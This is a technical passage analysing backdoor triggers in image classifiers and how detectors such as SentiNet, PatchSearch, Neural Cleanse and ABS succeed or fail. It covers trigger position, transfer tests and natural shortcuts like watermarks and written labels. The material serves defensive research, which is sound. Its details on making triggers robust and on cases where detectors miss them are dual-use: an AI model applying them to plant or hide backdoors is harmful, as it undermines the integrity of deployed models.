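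| Trigger | AUC with ResNet-50 | AUC with ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, relabelled | 97.2% | 8.4% |
| Patch, target class only | 48.7% | 50.3% |
| Photographic filter | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Cartoon blended over the picture | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Repeating wave pattern | 99.1% | 80.1% |

An AUC of 50%, the result when the attacker left the captions unchanged, means that the score ranked the pictures no better than chance. An AUC of 8.4% means that in about 92% of pairs of one clean and one poisoned picture, the clean one had the smaller mask and so looked more suspicious. The score separated the two groups well, but in the opposite direction from the one the method relies on. A defender who deleted the pictures with the smallest masks would have removed clean pictures and kept nearly all the poisoned ones.

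Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 91.6% for this trigger but lower it to 4.6% for the photographic filter on the same kind of network, and a defender doesn't know in advance which trigger the attacker used.

The patch succeeded on 99.8% of test pictures, so the backdoor wasn't weak. Huang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possibility is that the method is designed to reproduce the network's whole output, and a transformer's output may depend on many tiles of a triggered picture even when its label depends on only one. The poisoning rates also differed, at 0.01% for the ResNet and 0.1% for the transformer, which makes the networks harder to compare. Still, a trigger that covered 0.5% of the picture and almost always determined the label did not produce a small mask, so a trigger's area can differ from the area a network needs to preserve its output.

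### Comparing regions at equal area

Transfer rates are comparable only between regions of equal area, because a 90% rate at 5% of the area is a different finding from a 90% rate at 60%. A curve of transfer rate against area is more informative than any single rate. To draw one, the defender centres a small window on the most salient point of the source image, pastes its contents onto a fixed set of host images, and repeats this with larger and larger windows. A second curve shows how many hosts keep their own class when noise fills the same window.

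The table shows what two such curves might look like under the additive model. The hosts have the same invented leads as before, averaging 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and covering part of a host reduces its lead in proportion to the area hidden. The trigger fills 5% of its picture and adds 11.6 points when the window contains all of it, or proportionally less when the window contains only part of it. The rest of the picture adds nothing. The dog photograph contains 7 points of evidence, spread evenly across it.

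| Area of the window | Transfer, trigger | Transfer, dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 2.5% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 99.5% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 35% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 65% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Both curves reach the top, but the trigger's window has to cover only about 3% of the picture to switch half the hosts, while the dog photograph has to cover 50%. The area needed to switch half the hosts is a more useful summary than the transfer rate at one arbitrary size, because a defender who tested only one size could miss the gap between the two. There is no difference at 65% and very little at 1%.

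Real curves for natural features should rise earlier than this one, because a window centred on the dog's face starts with the strongest evidence. A fair comparison would therefore use salient windows from clean pictures, tested on the same host images at the same sizes. The result also depends on whether the window or the pattern grows. A larger window includes more of the source image, whereas Brown and colleagues enlarged the same toaster. Their curves show the effect of one object at different scales. Such a curve need not reach 100%, since the network might not classify an ear stretched over a whole picture as a dog.

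PatchSearch always compares regions of equal area, because every window in a run has the same width. SentiNet's masks vary in size from picture to picture, so it uses confidence under noise as an indirect measure of how much each mask covers. A defender could instead compare each suspect region only with clean regions of about the same size. This would need more clean pictures, especially for large regions, which may be rare in a small reference set.

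## How position changes the result

Two regions of equal area can give different results if they are in different places. A universal trigger works on images of any class, but it may not work in every part of an image. If every poisoned picture has a red square in its bottom-right corner, the network learns to ignore the rest of the picture when the square is there, but it learns little about how to treat a red square in the middle.

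In the additive model, position affects both sides of the condition for switching a host. If q is the place where the region lands, the host switches to the target class when

s(q) > m(q)

s(q) is the score the region adds at position q, and m(q) is the host's remaining lead after the region covers part of it. A trigger can weaken when it is moved, and an ordinary region can have more effect when it covers the host's main object.

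### Moving a trigger after training

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues (not the group that built TaintRadar) tested what happens when the trigger is moved after training. They trained a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a 3 × 3 black and grey square in the bottom-right corner of a quarter of the training pictures. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the square in that corner, but less than 50% of the time when they moved it by two or three pixels. Three pixels is the full width of the trigger, but under 10% of the picture's width.

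The training procedure probably made the networks unusually sensitive to the trigger's position. Li and colleagues cropped the clean pictures at random before stamping the trigger on, so the trigger always occupied the same pixels. An attacker who can only supply finished pictures has to stamp the trigger on before training. If the victim then crops the pictures at random, the trigger moves around, and the network should learn to recognize it despite shifts of a few pixels.

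The same group also changed the whole test picture, either by mirroring it or by shrinking it and randomly padding it back to size. The last column of the table shows networks whose poisoned training pictures were randomly changed in the same ways.

| Change to the triggered picture | Fixed trigger, VGG-19 | Fixed trigger, ResNet-34 | Varied trigger, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
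| Mirrored left to right | 1.1% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels and padded | 22.7% | 14.9% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and padded | 1.6% | 1.5% | 100% |

Mirroring and shrinking alter the trigger's appearance as well as its position, but position seems to matter more. A clean-label attack in the same study used a symmetrical trigger, which mirroring leaves unchanged, and its success rate on VGG-19 was 95.6% before mirroring and 95.7% after. The square's success rate stayed at 100% under shifts in colour and brightness, and under random noise strong enough to reduce accuracy on clean pictures to 36.4%. Of the changes in appearance, only darkening the square's grey pixels made the attack fail much more often. The attacks therefore worked despite a good deal of distortion if the trigger stayed visible and in its usual place.

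Varied training removed this weakness only within the range of changes it covered. When Li and colleagues shrank the test pictures by more than the four pixels used in training, the success rate again fell dramatically. Varied training also requires more poisoned pictures. The clean-label attack had fewer, and with varied training its success rate against VGG-19 on unchanged pictures fell from 95.6% to 86.0%.

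If a trigger works only at a fixed position, the result of a pasting test depends on where the region is pasted. A 3 × 3 region can go in 900 places on a 32 × 32 image, and only nine are within two pixels of a given corner. A defender who pasted a corner trigger at random would put it close enough to its trained position on about 1% of the host images, and would conclude that it was harmless. Pasting it at its original coordinates would give a transfer rate near 100%.

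### Where the detectors paste

SentiNet pastes each region onto other images at its original coordinates. Chou and colleagues don't discuss this choice, but it suits the two backdoors they tested, because the square was always in the corner and the yellow flower just below the word "stop". The detection rates therefore don't show whether either trigger would have worked in other positions.

The randomly placed toaster patches covered many positions, but their makers had optimised them to work in many places. An attacker who poisons data with a fixed trigger has not optimised the trigger in this way.

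In the PatchSearch experiments, Tejankar and colleagues placed the triggers at random but left a margin of 25% on every side. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, this confines the trigger to the central 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the area. The main text of their paper doesn't specify where PatchSearch pastes a candidate patch when it computes the poison score, and mentions random placement only for the final classifier step. This omission matters less than it would for a trigger with a fixed position, because the network had seen the trigger in many central positions. Self-supervised training on random crops probably makes the network even less sensitive to the trigger's position, since each crop changes where the trigger appears. The results don't show how well PatchSearch would detect a trigger that worked only in one corner.

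### Positions that are easier to learn

Other experiments train a new network for each trigger position and test it with the trigger in that same position. They measure how easily a network learns a trigger at each position, not what happens when the trigger moves after training.

Abad and colleagues tested the small squares described earlier in the four corners and the middle of the image. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the two smaller sizes worked about equally well in any corner but worse in the middle, where most of the networks had success rates of around 10%. With the largest square, position made no noticeable difference. The result was the opposite on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Triggers in the middle worked well, while those in the corners mostly had success rates near 0%, although a large green square reached as much as 40%.

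Abad and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because objects are centred in the first two datasets but generally not in TinyImageNet. Centring could explain why triggers work poorly in the middle of a digit image, where a small white square is easy to confuse with the strokes. It is less clear why off-centre objects would make corners work so poorly in TinyImageNet. Contrast also matters, since a black square in the corner of a digit image is nearly invisible against the black background. No position was best for every dataset, so a defender can't assume that triggers will be in corners.

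Face recognition gives a clearer pattern. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing everyday objects as triggers, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and clip-on earrings. With a quarter of the training pictures poisoned, six of the seven triggers succeeded at least 98% of the time on a VGG-16 network, but the earrings succeeded only 69% of the time. To find out whether the earrings' position was responsible, the researchers compared triggers on and off the face:

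| Trigger | Success on the face | Success off the face | Clean accuracy, on the face | Clean accuracy, off the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |

The researchers also edited the earrings into pictures at various distances and angles from the centre of the face, training three networks for each position. The success rate fell as the earrings moved farther from the centre. Heat maps of the network with the earring backdoor showed that it still relied mainly on facial features. The drop in clean accuracy is consistent with this. If the network barely responds to an earring, a poisoned photograph is effectively an ordinary photograph with the wrong name, and the contradictory labels make that person harder to recognise.

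Triggers placed off the face still succeeded 69% to 81% of the time, when chance is 10%, so Wenger and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that such triggers fail whatever their content. They also started from pretrained networks and retrained only the last two layers, so the earlier layers kept any existing insensitivity to the edges of the picture. The corner square in SentiNet's face experiment worked on most portraits, although it was normally well away from the face. Its makers had designed the pattern to activate particular neurons and then adjusted the weights to respond to it. A determined attacker can therefore overcome a weak position.

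Physical triggers also vary naturally in position because people move and wear things differently. Wenger and colleagues also rotated their training pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their size. Their backdoors should therefore tolerate small movements of the trigger much better than a backdoor trained on a square that always occupies the same nine pixels.

### How a network can depend on location

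A trigger's location affects the network's output, even though a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every point in a picture and its response should therefore move with the trigger. Most convolutional layers add a border of zeros around the picture, which makes a square touching the edge look different from the same square surrounded by image content. Some networks also end in layers with separate weights for each position in the final grid. Abad and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that convolutional networks sometimes use a feature's absolute location.

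Vision transformers usually add a position code to each tile of the image, so the same trigger gives the network a different input when it moves to another tile. Moving a trigger by a few pixels can also split it between two tiles. We should expect fixed triggers to be sensitive to movement in transformers too, but Li and colleagues' relocation results come only from convolutional networks.

The effect of position also depends on the training data. Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, and face datasets are usually cropped around the face. Training on such pictures does little to make a network treat a cat's ear in the far corner as strong evidence of a cat. Moving a natural image region can therefore weaken its effect on the prediction, just as moving a trigger can.

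A trigger's position can also be relative to an object. Liu and colleagues describe some triggers in the fourth round of TrojAI that work only at a specific point inside the foreground traffic sign. A test that pastes the region at its original coordinates will miss that point if the sign in the host image is somewhere else. The trigger could land on a building and have no effect.

The scanner ABS still flagged 137 of the 143 models with polygon triggers in that round, but it also flagged 355 of the 504 clean models. Liu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to having only two to five clean pictures per model, instead of the earlier ten to twenty, which makes it easy to find some pattern that works on all of them. They don't report separate results for the position-dependent triggers, so it's unclear how well ABS detects those.

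### Covering the main object

A small patch in a corner usually hides some sky or floor. The same patch in the centre may hide a dog's face, which removes much of the evidence against the target class. Suppose again that the leads of 1,000 hosts average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and that a patch over the main object removes 3 points from every lead, while one in a corner removes nothing. The additive model then gives these results:

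| Score the region adds | Hosts that switch, region in a corner | Hosts that switch, region over the object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise) | under 1 | 23 |
| 2 (a pair of ears) | 6 | 159 |
| 5 | 159 | 691 |
| 11.6 (the trained trigger) | 989 | over 999 |

The trigger hardly benefits from the better position because it was already strong enough for nearly every host, but the transfer rate of a moderately strong natural region rises from 16% to 69%. Subtracting the noise result only lowers the 69% to 67%. Noise over the object brings most hosts closer to the target class without switching them, and the region then provides the remaining push needed to switch them.

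This affects the comparison between triggers and natural regions. The salient part of an ordinary photograph tends to be near its centre, so a test that keeps the coordinates will often paste it over the host image's main object. A trigger from a corner lacks this advantage, so a large gap in its favour in such a test is good evidence that the trigger is stronger. If the defender instead pasted every region into a corner, natural regions would do worse, partly because they would no longer cover the host's object.

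*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) separates the effect of an adversarial patch's position from that of its appearance by exhaustively testing ten ready-made 50 × 50 pixel patches across positions without changing their content. Its method for choosing a good position finds the part of a picture that a segmentation model, which outlines objects, identifies most confidently. Presumably this often puts the patch on an object, where it may work better because it hides competing evidence, because networks give that part of the picture more weight, or both.

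The same ambiguity affects the face results. Sunglasses on a face hide the eyes, which help identify the wearer, and this could partly explain why they work better there than beside the face. Earrings cover much less, yet their success rate also rose to 99% on the face, so the network's sensitivity to position is the likelier explanation, at least for earrings.

### Crossing content with position

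To separate these effects, a defender can paste both the suspect region and noise onto the same hosts, once at the region's original coordinates and once at random ones. Each random position should be the same for the region and the noise, and the whole region should stay inside the picture. The defender records how many hosts switch to the target class in each of the four conditions, and how many keep their own class under noise. The effect of position on the region's content is then

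(region − noise, original position) − (region − noise, random position)

where each term is a transfer rate. The table gives invented results for regions of equal area. In every row, noise moves no more than 2% of hosts to the target class.

| Region, original position | Region, random position | Own class kept under noise, original | Own class kept under noise, random | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
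| 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% | The region works almost anywhere |
| 95% | 3% | 98% | 92% | The region depends on its position |
| 69% | 25% | 75% | 92% | Covering the host's object helps the region |
| 16% | 25% | 98% | 92% | A region from a corner now sometimes covers the object |
| 1% | 3% | 98% | 92% | The region does not transfer |

The first row fits a trigger trained in varied positions, but it also fits an adversarial patch or an unusually strong natural region. The second row fits the fixed squares of Li and colleagues. A defender could confirm that match by shifting the region one pixel at a time and recording where the effect disappears. If the defender tested only random positions, the second row would look almost the same as the last.

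The third row needs a further check, because a natural feature may be more effective in the centre even when it covers nothing important. The check is to repeat the test on host images whose main object is off-centre. If the region still transfers well from the centre of those images, its position explains the result. If the transfer rate drops, much of the original effect came from covering the main object.

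The last row is ambiguous for triggers like those in TrojAI's fourth round, because neither the original coordinates nor random ones would reliably put the region at the right point on the host image's sign. To test for these triggers, the defender needs a third position that matches where the region was relative to the object in the source image, which requires knowing where the object is in every host image.

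## Ordinary image content that transfers

A region that makes a model assign most host images to one class, almost wherever it is placed, may be a trigger, but it may also be a piece of an ordinary photograph. Researchers have found objects, marks and words that can change the answers of models trained on unpoisoned data. These cases are evidence against the second part of the claim, that natural regions do not transfer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each one works, which is often unclear because some of the evidence consists of a few edited pictures and the larger experiments mostly measured something other than a transfer rate.

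This section covers only content that comes from real pictures or closely imitates something in them. It excludes patterns optimised against a clean model. It also excludes *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) because the attacker changes the labels, even though the triggers are everyday objects already in the photographs.

### Whole objects that fit in a small area

Khaddaj and colleagues report that adding a tennis ball to pictures of other things makes an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They show a few examples in a figure but give no success rate, ball size or inert control. In a blog post about the work, they call the ball a reliable trigger and describe the overlay as a small yellow circle. If the overlay was a drawn circle instead of a ball cut from a photograph, the classifier needs even less than a real ball to make this prediction, but the example uses an imitation of natural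 content.

The ball probably transfers because of how ImageNet labels its pictures. Each picture has one label, and most pictures in the "tennis ball" class contain a small yellow ball with something else around it, such as grass, a racket or a hand. To classify these pictures correctly, the network has to give a small object more weight than a large and varied background. Training on poisoned pictures has much the same effect for a red square, with the main difference that the poisoned pictures' labels are false and the ball's label is correct.

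This also explains why the ball should transfer better than the real toaster that Brown and colleagues used as a control, which transferred poorly at small sizes. Photographs of toasters tend to show them large, so a network gets less training on toasters that fill a tenth of the picture.

Parts of objects can occasionally transfer too. Khaddaj and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other classes makes models more likely to answer "deer", but they don't say how much more likely. Deer are the only animals with antlers among CIFAR-10's ten classes. If the classes also included moose and elk, antlers would be weaker evidence for any one class.

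### A photographer's tag that meant "horse"

Other regions transfer because of an accidental correlation in the data. A well-known example is PASCAL VOC 2007, a competition dataset of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs often carried a copyright mark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Nobody who organised or entered the competition noticed the mark for years.

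In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made heat maps of the image regions behind a classifier's decisions. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. On some horse photographs, the map highlighted a line of text in the bottom left corner and little of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, at the bottom or bottom left.

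Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer detected a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier wrongly detected a horse. It did not make this error on the same picture without the tag, so the car and meadow alone were not the cause. They did not run a control with different text in the same corner, or publish a count of how many pictures the classifier would label differently because of the tag.

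Unlike the neural networks discussed so far, this classifier computed local descriptions of edges across a greyscale version of the picture, summarised them as a list of numbers called a Fisher vector, and gave the list to 20 linear detectors, one per class. The result was easier to obtain than a transfer in an ordinary network, because the "horse" score only had to cross its own threshold, whereas in a softmax classifier it would also have had to exceed the "car" score.

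The design also suggests that the tag's effect depended on its position. The classifier summarised eight areas separately (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), and the linear detectors had separate weights for each. If a tag always appeared at the bottom, the detectors would give it weight mainly there. Pasting it at its original coordinates, as SentiNet does, would keep it where it had the most weight, while moving it to the top would probably weaken its effect. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't report trying this.

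Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the Fisher-vector classifier with a neural network that had first trained on ImageNet. On the "horse" class, the two had almost the same average precision, 80.5% and 81.6%, so a test score would not have revealed the classifier's reliance on the tag. But removing the tag left the network's decision virtually unchanged. They attribute this to the network having already learned from ImageNet what horse-like animals look like. The comparison is imperfect because the network's later training used the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher-vector classifier used the 2007 edition.

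The better network had also learned an artefact, though a different one. The researchers had padded its input pictures to a square by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced plain strips of blue in pictures of aeroplanes. The network learned to use those strips as evidence for "aeroplane", and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers missed this artefact when they inspected the heat maps by hand.

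### The watermark on cardboard boxes

ImageNet has a similar accidental pattern on a larger scale. Many training pictures in its "carton" class are overlaid with Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact person. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits an earlier study with discovering that VGG-16 had learned to use these characters, which are usually at the centre of the picture.

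*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the two earlier ones led by a Li) measured the effect on all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. The researchers made a new mark instead of cutting one out of a training picture. They wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across the middle of every picture in half-transparent white. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the six characters are each 36 pixels high, so the line of text occupies a box of about 15% of the area, although the strokes cover far less.

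The mark reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. With the mark, the model classified pictures of a goldfish, a hen and an ostrich as "carton". But the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.56 percentage points, from almost nothing, so at most about 15% of the pictures can have had a "carton" probability above one half. The transfer rate could be a little higher, since a class can win with less than half the probability, but it would still be far below that of a trigger that succeeds 95% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't publish the exact rate.

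All figures in the table are changes in percentage points. The last column covers only pictures that really show cartons.

| Network and training | Accuracy lost | Rise in average "carton" probability | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
| ResNet-50, black boxes pasted in | 18.0 | 2.93 | 32 |
| ResNet-50, crops of other pictures pasted in | 14.8 | 1.92 | 22 |
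| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 8.7 | 1.20 | 34 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 6.2 | 0.82 | 34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION | 3.6 | 0.03 | 16 |

The difference between the last two columns fits the additive model. On a picture of a carton, the network already has some evidence for "carton", so a modest amount of added evidence from the mark is enough, while the same amount is usually too little on a picture of a goldfish. For the two CLIP models, the mark made almost no difference to the probability of "carton" on pictures in general, yet accuracy on cartons rose by 12 and 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too, which may be where CLIP learned the association.

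Training with pasted crops cut the rise in "carton" probability to a quarter of its value under standard training. Tejankar and colleagues likewise found that such training makes both triggers and clean patches less potent. Training with black boxes helped almost as much here, but it did almost nothing against the rottweiler trigger. The networks also differed in other details of their training, so it's unclear from the table which difference mattered.

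### Is it the writing or the covering?

Li and colleagues also put other text in the same place, still using ResNet-50. This serves as a rough inert control, though they didn't intend it as one.

| Text laid over the picture | Accuracy lost | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, Chinese | 26.6 | 40 |
| "Shortcut" twice, Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
| "Shortcut", Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |
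| "Shortcut", English | 6.4 | 8 |
| "One two three four five six", Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| First twelve letters of the alphabet | 5.5 | 4 |
| "Shortcut", Japanese | 2.7 | 18 |

Covering the middle of the picture with thin writing evidently lowers accuracy by a few points, not 27. English or Arabic text had little effect on cartons, while Chinese, Korean and Japanese text had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the network responds to the presence of a watermark and not to its meaning. They are right about meaning, but the look of the characters matters a great deal. Two lines of Chinese reduced accuracy by amounts that differed by 20 points, and Li and colleagues suggest that the simpler shapes of the numerals explain the smaller effect.

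They used the most damaging of the seven texts in their main experiment, partly for that reason and partly because it looked most like the marks in the training set. The 26.7-point drop is therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of an average watermark.

Much of that drop probably comes from pictures that were assigned to classes other than "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for those classes. They added seven random characters at a random position to each of 998 ImageNet pictures, ran the pictures with and without the writing through 20 ImageNet networks, and compared the raw score of every class. Chinese characters also tended to raise the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them.

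They measured how well a class's score separates marked pictures from unmarked ones. A score can do this perfectly by rising a little on every marked picture without ever becoming the highest, so the 285 classes don't count as 285 successful transfers. But because the characters were placed at random positions, the results do show that the networks' response didn't depend on the characters being at the centre.

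The sensitivity can persist when a network is retrained for a new task. Bykov and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Caltech-256, a different collection of pictures. Some of the new classes responded strongly to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the characters reduced the problem considerably. A defender who tested such a network could therefore find a suspicious response to writing that nothing in their own training pictures explains, because it came from ImageNet's pictures of cardboard boxes.

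### Words that a model can read

Bykov and colleagues found a more sensible pattern with Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals, which most raised the scores of classes that normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". This kind of response can cause errors, as it did when BagNets and VGG-16 mistook the miniskirt for a book jacket. These networks have learned what lettering looks like, but they could not have been using its meaning, because the strings were random.

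CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions, and captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so it can learn to connect a written word with the thing the word names. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Written words transfer more broadly than the horse tag or the tennis ball, each of which supports only one class. A model that has learned to recognize text can respond to many different words, so someone can choose the target class by writing its name by hand, without searching for a pattern or altering the training data. Written words are also natural image regions, because ordinary photographs often include shop signs, packaging and printed T-shirts.

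Noise is a poor control for a written label. It tests whether covering part of the apple matters, but not whether the effect comes from the word, the sheet of paper, or handwriting in general. A better control is the same sheet with a different word on it. If the "iPod" label changes the model's predictions on the host images to "iPod" and the "piano" label changes them to "piano", the model is responding to the words. If both labels change the predictions to "envelope", it is responding to the paper.

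### Searching for natural patches automatically

People found the examples so far by noticing something odd. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, searched for such examples systematically in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Their method, SNAFUE, looks for a natural picture that, when pasted into images of one chosen class, makes the network classify them as another.

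The method starts by generating artificial patches that make the network mistake images of a starting class for a target class. It records the network's second-to-last-layer features for these patches and for about 265,000 natural pictures, then keeps the 300 natural pictures whose features are most like those of the patches. It skips any picture for which the network already ranks the target among its ten most likely classes. It then pastes each of the 300 at random positions onto 50 images of the starting class and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most. Each patch measures 100 × 100 pixels on a 256 × 256 image, or about 15% of the area.

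The search found that cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles, and red or orange cars pushed its classifications towards "fiddler crab". Casper and colleagues attribute the first two effects to biases in the data and the third to the way the network represents images.

They define success as the share of hosts that the network assigns to the target when the patch is present, minus the share without the patch. The table gives results for pairs of classes that the network often confuses and for pairs that combine an item of clothing with something from traffic.

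| Patches | Number of patches | Worked on at least half the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, found by the search | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, cut from pictures of the target class | not stated | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, found by the search | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, 0.1% is one patch out of 1,000. Just over half of the natural patches changed at least one of their 50 hosts, but almost none worked reliably. The network could make these errors, since the artificial patches for the same pairs usually worked on more than half the hosts.

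Even these low figures are somewhat inflated. The search seems to have chosen its ten best patches on the same 50 images used to measure them, which favours patches that did well by chance. All the host images for a patch also came from one class, whereas a pasting test uses hosts of many kinds. There was no noise control, even though a patch of this size, placed at random, will sometimes hide the object.

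A more basic difference is that SentiNet's transfer test counts only hosts that move to the class of the image the region came from, and SNAFUE excludes the patches that could cause this. If pasting in a photograph of a cat makes the classifier label envelopes as cartons, SNAFUE has found an interaction between two pictures that SentiNet would miss, because SentiNet counts only the hosts that became "cat".

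The comparison group is therefore the most important row for the claim. Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of target-class pictures and screened them at the same ratio, keeping about one in thirty. They pasted these ordinary image pieces, preselected for their effect, onto pictures of a class that the network already has trouble classifying. Nearly 90% of the patches still failed to change the classification of half the host images. They would presumably have done worse on unrelated hosts, so the result is good support for the claim that most natural regions don't transfer.

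### What the strong regions share

The regions that do transfer are nearly sufficient for their class, meaning that in the training data the class is almost always right when the region is there. They needn't be necessary for it. Two proportions keep these ideas apart:

precision of r for class t = (training pictures with r that are labelled t) ÷ (all training pictures with r)

coverage of t by r = (training pictures with r that are labelled t) ÷ (all training pictures labelled t)

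The horse tag had a coverage of about 20%, and its precision must have been high because it appeared distinctively on horse pictures. A planted trigger with false labels similarly has a precision close to 100% and can have a small coverage. The tag is even more like a clean-label trigger, because it appeared on correctly labelled pictures of one class. Tejankar and colleagues put the trigger on half the pictures of the target category in their experiments.

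High precision can't be the whole explanation, because a cat's ear has it too. The rest of the cat is also evidence for the class, whereas a tennis ball has no other parts to provide evidence. For the Fisher-vector classifier, the tag must have been easier to learn than the horse, because the tag looks much the same every time while the horse varies in pose, size and colour.

This would also explain why the same mark can transfer in one model but not in another. The tag added little useful information for the neural network that had already learned about horse-like animals from ImageNet. Whether a region transfers therefore depends on the data and on what else the model can easily learn, so a list of dangerous objects or marks made for one model won't reliably apply to another.

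### Which of them would set off SentiNet

No published experiment ran SentiNet on these cases, so the last column is a judgement from the evidence above.

| Content | Evidence that it transfers | Would SentiNet raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | A few example pictures, no rate | Probably, if it is as reliable as described |
| Horse tag | A few edited pictures, no rate | Possibly, at the original coordinates |
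| Carton watermark | 50,000 pictures, average probability up 7.56 points | Probably not |
| "iPod" label | A labelled apple | Yes, if the label works on most other objects |
| Patches found by SNAFUE | 50 hosts per patch, 6.9% work on half of them | No, because the class that changes is the wrong one |

For the horse tag, a defender would also need a substitute for Grad-CAM, which doesn't apply to a Fisher-vector classifier. The watermark is half-transparent and lies across the box, so any cut-out from a real training picture would include cardboard. If the cut-out transferred, the defender couldn't tell how much the watermark had contributed.

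The tennis ball is the hardest case for the method because it is small and leaves most of the host image visible. If the defender sets SentiNet's boundary with 400 clean pictures drawn evenly from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there is about a 67% chance that none of them comes from the "tennis ball" class. The first tennis ball picture SentiNet receives could then look like an attack. If the sample does include a tennis ball picture, its point raises the boundary in the part of the plot where small, effective triggers lie, and some real triggers may pass.

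TRACE's comparison with reference pictures could clear the ball of suspicion, because it looks like a tennis ball. The copyright tag and the sheet of paper would still seem suspicious, because a tag doesn't look like a horse and a sheet of paper doesn't look like an iPod. A tag that got into the data by accident would fail this check, and so would a deliberately planted trigger.

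## Optimised patterns in clean models and the false alarms they cause

As adversarial patches show, a computer can often find a pattern that transfers between images by searching for pixels that push a clean network towards a chosen class. Because the search computes these patterns instead of cutting them from photographs, they are poor evidence about whether natural image regions transfer. They more directly challenge the inference that a network has been tampered with if a pattern transfers, since such a pattern can work on more than 90% of pictures in a network trained only on clean data.

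### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Defenders run this search deliberately. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, tries to recover a planted trigger from a finished model and a few clean pictures. A well-known method, Neural Cleanse, takes each class t in turn and adjusts a pattern δ and a mask m to minimise

average loss of f((1 − m)·x + m·δ) for class t + λ·Σ m

The expression inside f is the stamping formula, and the average runs over the defender's clean pictures. The first term falls as the network assigns more of the stamped pictures to t. The second term is the sum of the mask's values, which penalises large patterns, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the search finds an unusually small pattern for some class, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor.

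ABS, the scanner whose false alarms rose steeply as its size limit increased, first narrows the search. It raises the activity of individual neurons to find those that push the output towards one class, then searches for a patch that activates them.

Both methods assume that a pattern is unlikely to be small and effective unless someone planted it.

When that assumption fails, a scanner's false alarm is more misleading than one from SentiNet. SentiNet inspects incoming pictures, so if it flags an optimised patch on a clean network, somebody has put that patch in front of the camera. A scanner inspects the model and computes the pattern itself, so it can report tampering that never happened.

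### Natural backdoors in ordinary models

Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models, of which 40 classified images, 14 processed text and two analysed computer code. They counted an image pattern as a natural backdoor only if it was no larger than the planted triggers of the same kind.

Their clearest example is a pattern of about 22 × 22 pixels for a clean VGG16. It covers 0.9% of the image, about a fifth of the area of the planted patch they compare it with. With the pattern added, the network assigned 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to the target class. The search used only 300 images, so the pattern worked on many images that were not used to make it.

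The result was similar on 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The best patch pattern for each network worked on 75.9% to 95.5% of the test pictures, averaging 88.3%. Each network's figure is the highest among five or six target classes. The figures also include pictures that already belonged to the target class, but excluding those would lower the average only to about 87%.

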